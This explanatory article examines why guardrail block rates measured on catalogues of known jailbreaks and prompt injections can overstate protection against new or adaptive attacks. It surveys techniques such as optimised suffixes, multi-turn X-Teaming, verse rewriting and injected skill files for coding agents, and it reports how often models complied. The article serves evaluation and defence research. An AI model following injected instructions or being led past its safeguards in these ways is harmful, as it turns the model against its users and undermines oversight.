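# Why block rates on known attacks can overstate robustness to new ones

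## Block rates, attack catalogues and what counts as a new attack

A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. Companies add guardrails to chatbots and similar products because determined users can still get past the models' own safety training. A common measure of a guardrail is its block rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that it stops. Testers usually take those attempts from an attack catalogue, a fixed collection of previously recorded attacks. Real attackers can also invent new attacks or design them for the specific guardrail they face, so a guardrail can have a high block rate and still protect poorly.

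Suppose a vendor tests a guardrail against a catalogue of 1,000 attacks, the guardrail blocks 980 of them, and the vendor advertises a 98% block rate. A buyer can conclude that if someone sends the same 1,000 inputs to the same version of the product, it will block about 980. But she wants to know what share of the attacks on her own system it will stop, and most of those attacks do not exist yet. To estimate that share from the 98%, she has to assume that future attackers will behave much like the people whose attacks are in the catalogue. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, but the block rate is not evidence for it.

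### What the rates count

The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them instead of the user's task when it reads the text on the user's behalf. The user is often the victim. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this "indirect" prompt injection and also includes a "direct" kind that the user types. Below, "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind.

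An attacker who gets past the guardrail has not yet won. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and comparison of jailbreak guardrails, count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then produces the harmful content. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It is not always 100% minus the block rate, since the model may refuse a request that the guardrail allowed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defence wrongly blocks. The counts in this table are invented:

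| | The 98% guardrail | A filter that blocks everything | No guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 980 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Let through, but the model refuses | 8 | 0 | 600 |
| Let through, and the attacker succeeds | 12 | 0 | 400 |
| Harmless inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly blocked | 30 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Block rate | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | 1.2% | 0% | 40% |
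| False positive rate | 3% | 100% | 0% |

A block rate on its own is worth very little, because a vendor can usually raise it by making the filter stricter. A filter that blocked every input would have a perfect block rate, but the product would be unusable. Even blocking 3% of harmless requests, as the guardrail in the table does, is a bigger problem than it looks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless requests. The guardrail blocks 980 of the attacks and 29,970 of the harmless requests, or about 31 harmless requests for every attack.

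A false positive rate depends on the prompts used to measure it, just as a block rate does. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven safeguards around a language model. They set each safeguard that had an adjustable threshold to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, but the full stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts in their test. Some of those prompts resembled the harmful ones, so the stack would presumably refuse ordinary users less often.

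The same experiments show how far block rate and ASR can diverge. One of the seven safeguards is a likelihood filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as strings of gibberish. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried it in front of Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. The filter blocked none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but only 7% succeeded, because the model seldom complied. It also blocked none of 100 fluent prompts optimised by a search program, and 72% of those succeeded.

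ASR is closer to what the buyer cares about, but it is harder to measure because someone must judge whether each answer is harmful enough to count as a success. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which these automated judges did no better than chance on average under the conditions of robustness testing. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a person label 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and the person counted 494 successes where the automated graders had counted 402. One advantage of the block rate is that a log shows whether the guardrail blocked each input, so two testers with the same inputs and the same guardrail should agree on it.

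### Whose attacks?

Neither rate means much without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could alter the model's internals, and no filter can be expected to survive that. The guide also recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since designers cannot count on keeping it secret.

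A catalogue test also has a threat model, though testers do not always write it down. The assumed attacker sends previously recorded prompts, tries each one once, learns nothing from failure and does not know about the guardrail. If a shop's chatbot mostly attracts bored customers with a prompt copied from a forum, a block rate of 98% may be close to the truth. But that figure does not measure how well the guardrail would stop a determined attacker with a week to spare. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that jailbreak success depends on the threat model, the number of attempts, the evaluator and the defence's settings, and they avoid comparing figures across papers that differ on these points.

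### Four degrees of novelty

An attack is new to a guardrail if it is absent from the data that developers used to build the guardrail, regardless of when the attack was invented. A trick from 2023 is new to a guardrail whose developers never collected it. Newness is also a matter of degree. For example, a bookshop's chatbot must not give away the endings of detective novels. The developers of its guardrail have a catalogue of attacks that includes a message in which a customer asks the chatbot to speak as the detective, now retired.

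1. The same attack replayed: a customer pastes in the catalogued message word for word.
2. A new instance of a known family, a family being a group of attacks that share a technique. The technique here is role-play, and the customer now casts the chatbot as the butler writing his memoirs.
3. A new family: the customer asks for a crossword in which one of the answers is the culprit's name, and nothing in the catalogue uses puzzles.
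4. An attack designed against this defence, or adaptive attack: the customer watches how this particular guardrail reacts and reworks the request until it passes.

Whether a technique is new is a separate question from whether somebody has aimed it at a given defence, so the designed attack is not simply newer than the new family. The customer with the crossword may have used a new technique without thinking about the guardrail. The customer who reworks her request may use only role-play, the one technique that the catalogue covers, and succeed by trying one character after another. A guardrail can therefore do well against new techniques and badly against attacks aimed at it, or the reverse.

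In *MechAudit-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on attacks that were new to it but not designed to evade it. The detector uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. When the researchers withheld some attack methods from the detector's training, it caught 81.1% of attacks that used those methods, with a false positive rate of 0.70%. When they withheld a whole category of related methods, it caught 78.1%, only three points fewer, though it missed about a fifth of the attacks in both cases. Guo and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so these results don't show how well it would catch attacks designed to evade it.

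Old techniques can still beat a defence when they are aimed at it, as happened with Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter. They first tested the filter on 100 harmful requests that all carried the same precomputed gibberish suffix, a well-known type of attack, and it blocked every one. Then they ran a search that took the filter into account and built prompts from a fixed pool of 30 fluent sentences, in the style of a method that other researchers had published in 2024. At the same threshold, the filter blocked none of the 100 resulting prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences by tuning existing kinds of attack to each one.

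The boundary between a new instance and a new family is less firm than the bookshop example suggests. Guo and colleagues sort 40 published attack methods into eight categories and count several prompt templates from one method as a single entry. They group one of those methods, DrAttack, which breaks a harmful request into parts that are harder to detect, with attacks that rephrase or persuade, and they put ciphers and encodings in a separate category. Wang and colleagues put DrAttack and encodings together, as "implicit" jailbreaks. The difficulty of testing a guardrail on a withheld category therefore depends partly on whose categories the tester used, and a claim that the guardrail handles new families should include the list of categories.

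### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and unfamiliar data

The vendor's test of 1,000 attacks is a static evaluation, which replays the same attacks against every defence. In an adaptive evaluation, testers study the defence and change their attacks to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues call success against attackers who do not adapt "necessary but not sufficient", and they doubt that testing against such attackers is very informative. Their doubt seems excessive for a buyer who expects mostly copied prompts, but it is justified for anyone who wants to call a defence robust without qualification.

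A catalogue block rate can overstate robustness partly because it is an average, with each recorded attack counted once, while robustness to an adaptive attacker depends on the worst case. An attacker with a given goal can discard failed prompts and needs only one that works, so the guardrail protects against that goal only if it blocks every prompt the attacker has the resources to find. A guardrail could block 98% of all the prompts ever written for a purpose and still fail to stop an attacker from achieving it.

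Even similar block rates across several attacks can overstate robustness to a new one. The strongest member of Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack was a guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and responses. It blocked 98% of the plain requests, 98% of those with the suffix and 96% of the fluent prompts that the search had optimised. That search took the guard model into account, and attack success with the guard in place was 3%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a different adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites its own prompts, attack success rose to 19% with a thirtieth of the search budget.

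Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data the system later receives. It can be a problem even when nobody is adapting to the defence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists model updates, revised prompts, new documents, added tools and changing user behaviour as sources of this shift, alongside attackers who adapt. The attacks in a public catalogue may already be familiar to a system, because developers can train it on them or tune a filter until it passes the test. A static evaluation on newly written attacks removes that advantage, but those attacks are still not adapted to the defence.

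The effect of familiarity on block rates can be hard to measure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guardrail models were 91% accurate on prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and 24% accurate on prompts the researchers wrote themselves. Familiarity may explain some of that gap, but the new prompts also placed the malicious intent in plausible professional settings and avoided openly harmful words, which makes them harder to recognise even for a guardrail that has seen neither set. To isolate the effect of novelty, a tester would need old and new prompts of about equal subtlety.

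A block rate measured on a catalogue of attacks may overstate robustness to attacks outside it, by an amount that depends on the defence, the catalogue and the attacker. The general concern is uncontroversial. Vassilev and colleagues write that a defence's effectiveness depends on unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and that new defences often look powerful until somebody tries a type of attack that their designers had not foreseen. The size of the overstatement is uncertain, and the evidence so far is mixed. One filter's block rate fell from 100% to zero, while a detector lost only three points when a whole category was missing from its training. A block rate can also understate protection. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, a simple classifier that reads the middle layer of the model, blocked 22% of requests with the gibberish suffix and 89% of the same requests in plain words.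 A buyer whose users mostly ask in plain words would get more protection from it than a catalogue of suffix attacks suggests.

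## How attack catalogues are compiled and what they leave out

Most catalogued attacks start with someone finding a prompt that works on a particular model and posting it on a forum or describing it in a paper. Researchers assembling a dataset copy the prompt or write a program that produces more like it. Other researchers test models and guardrails on the dataset, and developers may train their next products on it. Catalogues leave out many attacks because researchers can only collect what they come across, and a criminal with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Catalogued attacks may also be old by the time anyone tests a guardrail on them.

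### Four well-known catalogues

The terms "benchmark" and "dataset" can refer to quite different things. JailbreakHub gathers jailbreak prompts that people shared online. JailbreakBench supplies harmful requests, which testers turn into attacks using any method they choose. HarmBench combines harmful requests with a set of attack methods. AgentDojo tests prompt injection against agents, which are models that can use software tools, by placing the injected instructions in a tool's output.

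The first two sizes in the table are for the samples Wang and colleagues used to compare guardrails. The other two come from *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), a reanalysis of the published results of several safety benchmarks.

| Catalogue | Published | Source of the attacks | Size | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | 2024 | Prompts that people shared online | 1,000 prompts, sampled from a 2023 file | Originally, chatbots available by 2023 |
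| JailbreakBench | 2024 | Harmful requests that testers turn into attacks | 100 requests | The tester's choice; here Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 16 attack methods applied to harmful requests | 54,581 results | 29 models |
| AgentDojo | 2024 | 15 families of injected instructions | 33,119 runs | 28 configurations of models and defences, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The AgentDojo results are less thorough than they look, because testers ran 12 of the 15 attack families on only one configuration. Bhatti and Vaddina found that only 478 of the 7,735 scenarios had been run on all 28 configurations, and those 478 all came from a single family. Ranking the 28 configurations on equal terms therefore compares them on only one kind of injection.

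### One guardrail, nine attacks

Wang and colleagues put several guardrails in front of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and ran nine attacks against each. One guardrail was Prompt Guard, a lightweight classifier that Meta released in July 2024.

| Attack | What it does | Attempts | Prompt Guard's block rate | ASR without a guardrail | ASR with Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub sample | Reuses prompts found online | 1,000 | 100% | 7.8% | 0% |
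| LLM-Fuzzer | Mutates human-written templates | 100 | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GCG | Adds an optimised, unreadable suffix | 100 | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Optimises readable prompts | 100 | 58% | 2% | 2% |
| TAP | Has another language model write the prompts | 100 | 6% | 13% | 17% |
| DrAttack | Splits a request into less suspicious parts | 100 | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| MultiJail | Asks in Bengali | 315 | 0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
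| ActorAttack | Spreads the request over a conversation | 600 | 0.5% | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| X-Teaming | Does the same, adapting as it goes | 100 | 0% | 91% | 91% |

Prompt Guard's block rate is 40% if each attack counts equally and 50% if each attempt counts equally. It would be 100% on a catalogue of only the first two attacks and zero on one of only Bengali prompts. Each figure is a correct average over a different mix of attacks, and whoever compiles the catalogue decides the mix, often without thinking about it.

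GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons about a prompt before judging it, has the same problem, even though its average ASR of 13.5% was the lowest in the comparison. X-Teaming succeeded against it 92% of the time, while none of the other eight attacks succeeded more than 14.3% of the time. Without X-Teaming, GuardReasoner's average would be 3.7%, and a vendor could report that figure by testing on a catalogue with no adaptive conversations.

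### Attacks that had already stopped working

In the column for Llama 3 8B without a guardrail, only 7.8% of the JailbreakHub prompts succeeded. Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 of them, but about 920 would have failed anyway, so its 100% block rate mostly reflects attacks that posed no danger to this model. The model's developers may have trained it against such prompts, or the prompts may never have suited it. Prompt Guard helped Llama 3 more against LLM-Fuzzer, where it also blocked every attack and reduced ASR from 49% to zero.

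Patched attacks are also a problem in research on computer-using agents, which operate a browser or a desktop for a user. According to Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, recent papers report that prompt injections succeed against such agents in 42% to 98% of attempts. Saban wrote plain-language imitations of the attacks in four of these papers and tried them 40 times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None succeeded. Together with Saban's other hand-written attacks on multi-step browser tasks, the count was 0 of 140, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. (Saban excluded two apparent successes on a banking task because the correct answer had changed during the experiment.)

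Both models would get a perfect score on a catalogue of these imitations, but it is hard to know how much of that score would reflect robustness. Saban attributes most of the gap to wording. Some of the original attacks came from reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model is rewarded whenever its text works. The resulting text can look very unlike the natural-sounding attacks that developers train models to reject. A researcher who imitates such an attack from its description reproduces the technique but not the text that made it effective.

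That explanation is plausible, but Saban's experiments don't establish it. The high success rates came mostly from older models, and newer ones may be harder to attack. Saban cites Anthropic's figures for browser injection, which fell from 49.36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6. Saban also ran a limited automated search for better wording, with five attempts per attack, and it failed in all 100 runs. A stronger search might do better. Saban planned to run the imitations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the original targets, which would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic retired the model first. In four of the six papers Saban audited, the target model has been retired and the researchers never released the attack text. Nobody outside those teams can now add the real attacks to a catalogue or check the published rates.

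### Fewer attacks than entries

A catalogue can have many entries but few different attacks. Bhatti and Vaddina examined 1,342 recorded attacks on coding agents and found that they were repeated runs of six fixed texts. In the AgentDojo results, 949 scenarios cover only 40 groups of user tasks. The JailbreakHub file combines jailbreak prompts with forbidden questions, so the same prompt can appear again with a different question.

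Repeated runs help measure how reliably one attack works, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They are much less useful for estimating how well a guardrail will block other attacks. If 700 of the 1,000 entries in a catalogue were variants of one role-play prompt, a filter that recognised only those variants would have a block rate of 70%.

Near-duplicates also make the usual test of a trained detector unreliable. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of such a catalogue for testing, the detector will be trained on close relatives of most of the test items. It may then do very well on attacks that are new only in that their exact strings weren't in the training data. Setting aside whole groups of related attacks avoids this, provided somebody has grouped them sensibly.

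Public test items can also leak into training data. Meta could have trained Prompt Guard on the JailbreakHub prompts, which were public by 2023, because it released the guardrail in 2024. If it did, Prompt Guard's perfect result on those prompts would be less impressive. The classifier could have reached the same block rate by learning to recognise jailbreaks in general, by having seen these ones before, or by picking up on quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with attacks. If the developer does not publish its training data, a buyer has no good way to rule out such a leak.

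### Missing languages and forms

Prompt Guard let through all 315 Bengali prompts. GuardReasoner let through 35% of them, compared with at most 7% for each of the five attacks at the top of the table. A tester with an English-only catalogue would have missed both failures. It is unclear how much they matter, because only 4.4% of the Bengali prompts succeeded against Llama 3 8B on its own. Wang and colleagues do not separate refusals from poor answers, and a model with better Bengali might give more harmful answers.

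Catalogues leave out literary forms, such as verse, as well as languages. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test using 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The researchers told a language model to rewrite each request as verse without changing its meaning or adding anything harmful, then gave both versions to 25 models from nine companies. The prose versions succeeded 8.08% of the time and the verse versions 43.07%.

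This is a cleaner test of novelty than most because each poem has a prose counterpart that asks for the same thing, so mainly the form changes. Some meaning presumably shifted in the rewriting, though. The researchers checked that each poem stayed in its original category of harm, which doesn't guarantee that it makes exactly the same request.

The average hides large differences between models. Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar attack success rates in prose, at 2.93% and 2.27%. In verse, Qwen3-Max's rate rose to 55.44% and Haiku's fell to 0.60%. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from the results on the original catalogue. Haiku's result also contradicts the word "universal" in the paper's title, and the rates for several OpenAI models changed little. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 1.10% to 6.14%.

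The exact rates should be treated with some caution. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and they could count an answer as unsafe for going along with a harmful request even if it contained little useful detail. One of the judges, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the poems and was among the models under test. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the judges and people who checked a sample of 600 answers. They did not test separate guardrails, which might have blocked more of the poems or fewer. The experiment therefore measures how the models themselves respond to verse with their providers' default settings.

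A catalogue that omits categories of harm can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. Bhatti and Vaddina took published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. From pairs of models, they chose the one that was safer on part of the data and checked the choice on the rest. When they divided the requests at random, the chosen model gave harmful answers 0.3 percentage points more often, on average, than the model they would have picked with hindsight. The difference was 4.5 points when the remaining requests came from categories not used to make the choice. The effect was much weaker elsewhere. On HarmBench, the difference was 0.2 points when whole attack methods were held out and 0.1 points with a random split. Across the seven datasets, the effect passed the statistical test set in advance on only three.

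### Missing attack surfaces

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of Saban's hand-written attacks on multi-step browser tasks, but did badly on a different attack surface (a place where an attacker can get text into a system, such as a web page, an email or a file). There, the attack came in a skill file, a document of instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. Against Sonnet 4.6, one method succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts and two others never did, so the average success rate of 33.3% is far from the rate for any single method. Against GPT-5.4, the best of six methods succeeded in 79 of 100 attempts, and the average was 66.8%.

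Bhatti and Vaddina found a similar contrast when they reanalysed Saban's data. Attacks through skill files succeeded in 50.5% of runs across five models, ranging from 26.3% to 94.2% by model. Because the attacks are the same, this does not independently confirm Saban's result. The set is also narrow, since all the attacks try to steal data and 91% of the runs without a defence belong to one domain. The model with the lowest rate was also the automated judge of its own runs, so that rate may be too low.

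The browser and coding tests differ in their attacks and grading as well as their surface, so Saban is wrong to describe the surface as the only difference. In the browser tests, a program looked for particular actions, while in the coding tests, a language model read the transcript and decided whether the attack had worked. Some of the gap may come from better attacks rather than a weaker surface. But the distinction hardly matters to a company whose coding agent loads skill files from strangers, because it could learn very little about its own risk from a perfect record against web pages.

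Even within the browser, results depend on where the attack appears. In a smaller test of attacks that the agent sees on screen, Saban found that the models began to carry out the attacker's instructions in 1 of 30 cases when the text was in a pop-up, and in 5 of 20 when it was part of the page's ordinary content. A catalogue made up mainly of pop-up attacks would miss most of this weakness.

### Tests that are too easy and tests that are too hard

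A catalogue can cover the right attack surface but contain attacks too weak to distinguish between defences. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests two simple filters, which it calls firewalls. One acts on what the agent sends to its tools and the other on what the tools send back. The paper reports that they achieved perfect security on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, while the agents remained useful for ordinary tasks. It attributes much of this result to the benchmarks, which have flawed measures of success, software bugs and, most importantly, weak attacks. It proposes testing defences with a sequence of stronger attacks that ends with adaptive ones.

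The figures in *False Floors* fit that diagnosis. In the 478 AgentDojo scenarios that every configuration faced, the injection succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet only once (0.21%). Adding a guardrail to that model could therefore prevent at most one successful attack. The guardrail's developer could truthfully report a near-zero attack success rate for the whole system, even though the guardrail contributed almost nothing.

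Selection can also have the opposite effect, making a model look weaker than it is. People usually save an attack because it worked, and some attacks work by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 prompts on a model, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding on any given try. About 50 succeed, and she catalogues them. If she tries those 50 again on the same model, she should expect two or three to succeed, but a reader could mistake the catalogue for a list of 50 reliable attacks.

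Selection can affect measured block rates even when luck plays no part. A catalogue of proven attacks is harder to block than the mix of good and bad attempts a real system receives, so a guardrail may block a smaller share of the catalogue than of those attempts. Bisconti and colleagues also tested 20 hand-written poems, which succeeded 62% of the time, against 43% for the machine-written verse. They call the hand-written poems "curated" and label them the "Top 20" in a table of results. If these poems were the best of a larger number, 62% overstates how often an ordinary hand-written poem would succeed.

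Attacks also tend to work best on the models their authors used to develop them. Bhatti and Vaddina cite a study in which researchers optimised injections on open models and then tried them on four leading commercial ones. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on three of the four and 7.7% on the other. Saban also points out that published headlines often give the figure for the most vulnerable model in the study. One of the papers in Saban's audit reported success rates of 43% on DeepSeek-R1 and 13% on GPT-5. A company that runs GPT-5 and plans around the 43% figure would be too pessimistic, at least about that attack.

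Catalogues probably also contain too many unusual techniques, because it is easier to publish a paper about a new cipher than about asking a chatbot for something harmful in plain words. Yet plain requests sometimes work. In the verse experiment, Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, gave unsafe answers to 22.9% of the 1,200 prose prompts, which used no jailbreak technique.

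## What a block rate can and cannot estimate

A block rate is an average over attack families. It depends on how well the guardrail handles each family and also on how common each family is in the test:

B = Σ w_f × b_f

Here B is the overall block rate, w_f is family f's share of the attacks, and b_f is the share of that family's attacks that the guardrail blocks. The Σ adds up the products over all families.

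A catalogue test measures the block rate b_f for each attack family in the catalogue and combines these rates using the catalogue's own weights w_f. To work out the block rate on real attacks, a buyer needs the attackers' weights and the block rates for uncatalogued families.

### When attackers change the mix

Suppose a guardrail blocks 98% of attacks from known families and 35% of attacks from new ones. If a tenth of attacks come from new families, the overall block rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 35%, or 91.7%.

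| Share of attacks from new families | Overall block rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 41.3% |
| 100% | 35% |

The guardrail is the same in every row. Attackers will tend to move down the table over time because they give up or try something else when an attack fails, and repeat and share the attacks that work.

A buyer would not normally know the 35%. If she knew only that a tenth of attacks would come from new families, she could calculate that the overall rate is between 88.2%, if the guardrail blocks none of them, and 98.2%, if it blocks them all. If she doesn't know that share either, the catalogue result sets no useful limit on the overall rate.

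The weights can also invalidate a comparison between two products whose vendors used different catalogues. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on attack success rates that are not comparable.

### The average and the worst case

An attacker who can choose between families will use the one that works best, so the figure that matters against him is the lowest b_f among the families he knows, rather than an average across families. Prompt Guard, for example, would stop someone who only copies the prompts in Wang and colleagues' JailbreakHub sample but would do nothing against someone who can run X-Teaming.

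The family of attacks with the lowest block rate may not be the most dangerous. Prompt Guard also blocked none of the Bengali prompts, but few of them succeeded even without a guardrail. To find the worst case, a tester should therefore look for the family with the highest attack success rate against the whole system.

The block rate for a single attack family is still an average over prompts, so it can be high even if one prompt gets through every time. An attacker who finds that prompt can keep using it.

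### What a confidence interval covers

A vendor can attach a confidence interval to a block rate, which may make the figure look more reliable than it is. Suppose a tester draws 300 attacks at random from a large pool and the guardrail blocks them all. Its true miss rate on that pool could still be above zero. If the miss rate were p, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the guardrail misses no more than about 1% of attacks drawn the same way. (A common shortcut for this bound is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

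If the pool contains no attacks in verse, the bound does not apply to verse. With 30,000 trials and no misses, the bound would fall to 0.01%, but the tester would know no more about verse. A larger sample reduces sampling error but can't correct for a pool that leaves out a kind of attack.

Likewise, the 2.6% upper limit on the success rate from Saban's 140 failed attacks on browser agents applies only to similar hand-written attacks, not to the optimised attacks that some of Saban's imitated.

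The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same text are not. If an agent had resisted all 1,342 runs of the six texts that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, the shortcut would have put its miss rate below 0.23%. But for estimating how many other texts would work, the sample size is closer to six, and six failed attacks are compatible with up to 39% of such texts working.

### Estimating the share of new families

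Evaluators can sometimes estimate how common unseen families are from a sample of attacks. The usual method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of families that appear exactly once in the sample by the total number of attacks in it. If 12 families appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 attacks, the estimated chance that the next attack belongs to a new family is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

This works because we can treat any attack in the sample as the next to arrive after the other 999. Its family is new only if none of those 999 belong to it, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 attacks.

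The 1.2% is an estimate of w for all the new families together, and it gives no information about b, the share of those attacks that the guardrail would block. But w is so small that b hardly affects the overall block rate, so on these figures the buyer could mostly ignore new families. If the guardrail blocks 98% of known attacks, its overall rate must lie between 96.8% and 98.0%.

The estimate is imprecise for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formal guarantee that, for 1,000 independent samples and 95% confidence, allows an error of about 16 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as about 17%. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the error will usually be much smaller. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on software testing, cites another result that limits the typical error to below about 3 points for a sample of this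 size, but that bound is still more than twice the estimate.

The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a family. It is zero if she puts all 1,000 attacks into one family, because no family then appears exactly once, and 100% if she treats every attack as its own family. A family that has appeared two or three times no longer counts as new, though that is too few examples to measure a block rate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) addresses this last problem by extending the Good–Turing approach to conditions that a system has met fewer than some minimum number of times.

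### Lessons from software fuzzing

Böhme applied the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to try to make it crash. He borrowed the idea from ecologists, who use the estimate to calculate the chance that the next insect they catch belongs to a species they have not recorded. In fuzzing, a "species" can be a particular path through the code of the program being tested.

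In one experiment, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the estimate was below 1 in a million. AFL had found no crashes, so any input that caused one would have to take a new path. The estimate was therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would reveal a detectable bug.

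This limit holds only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If it never produces very large files, the estimate does not cover bugs that only large files trigger. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot trap species smaller than its mesh. Similarly, an attack catalogue in English does not cover attacks in other languages, and counting within the catalogue will not reveal that gap.

The method also assumes that the chance of drawing each species stays roughly constant, which is not quite true of AFL. AFL keeps inputs that reach new paths and generates variations on them, so it gets better at finding new paths as it runs. Böhme (2018) found that the estimates were reasonably accurate anyway. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers that learn in this way. An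 engineer who relied on them might stop testing far too early, and reaching the level of risk she wanted could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

Attackers who choose their attacks are a more serious problem than an adaptive fuzzer. Suppose the 1,000 attacks came from people copying prompts off a forum, and the guardrail's developer then blocks all of those prompts. The 1.2% estimate describes what the next person would send if nothing had changed, but people who want to succeed now have a reason to use attacks that were not in the sample. The share of attacks from new families could rise to 50% in a week, and nothing in the original data would predict it.

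The assumption fails for catalogues even before attackers react, because compilers do not draw attacks at random. HarmBench, for example, applies each of its attack methods to many harmful requests. If each method counts as a family, no family appears just once, so the benchmark's design makes the estimate zero. A company's own logs are a better source, but attacks that fooled the guardrail and went unnoticed will not be labelled as attacks in them. New families are presumably overrepresented among these missed attacks, so an estimate from the logs would be too low.

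*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter method for AI agents, which puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. Developers can check that limit after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a good result by luck. In simulations using records of real coding sessions, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is a lot of testing for a modest assurance. The failures were an agent's ordinary mistakes, with no attacker trying to cause them.

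The method can handle a test that differs from real use, but only if the tester knows how much more or less often each kind of task comes up in real use than in the test. For attacks, that means knowing in advance what attackers will do. Li and colleagues also point out that if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one observation to the next, the problem would be "hopeless", since past observations would carry no information about the future. Limited skill, time and money constrain an attacker who adapts to a guardrail, but not enough for the method's guarantee to apply.

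### Repeated attempts

Most catalogue tests send each attack once, but a real attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

That calculation assumes that every target (a particular harmful request that an attacker wants a model to answer) is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that the model never answers half of the targets and answers the other half 2% of the time. The average success rate on a single try is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker will have succeeded on only 43% of targets, and more tries can never get him beyond 50%.

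| Tries per target | Every target at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% | Rates spread out, averaging 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is an example of a model used in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, most targets have success rates very close to zero and a few have rates well above 1%, so a few targets break quickly and the rest take many tries. From 100 tries onwards, each tenfold increase in tries breaks about a fifth of the remaining targets.

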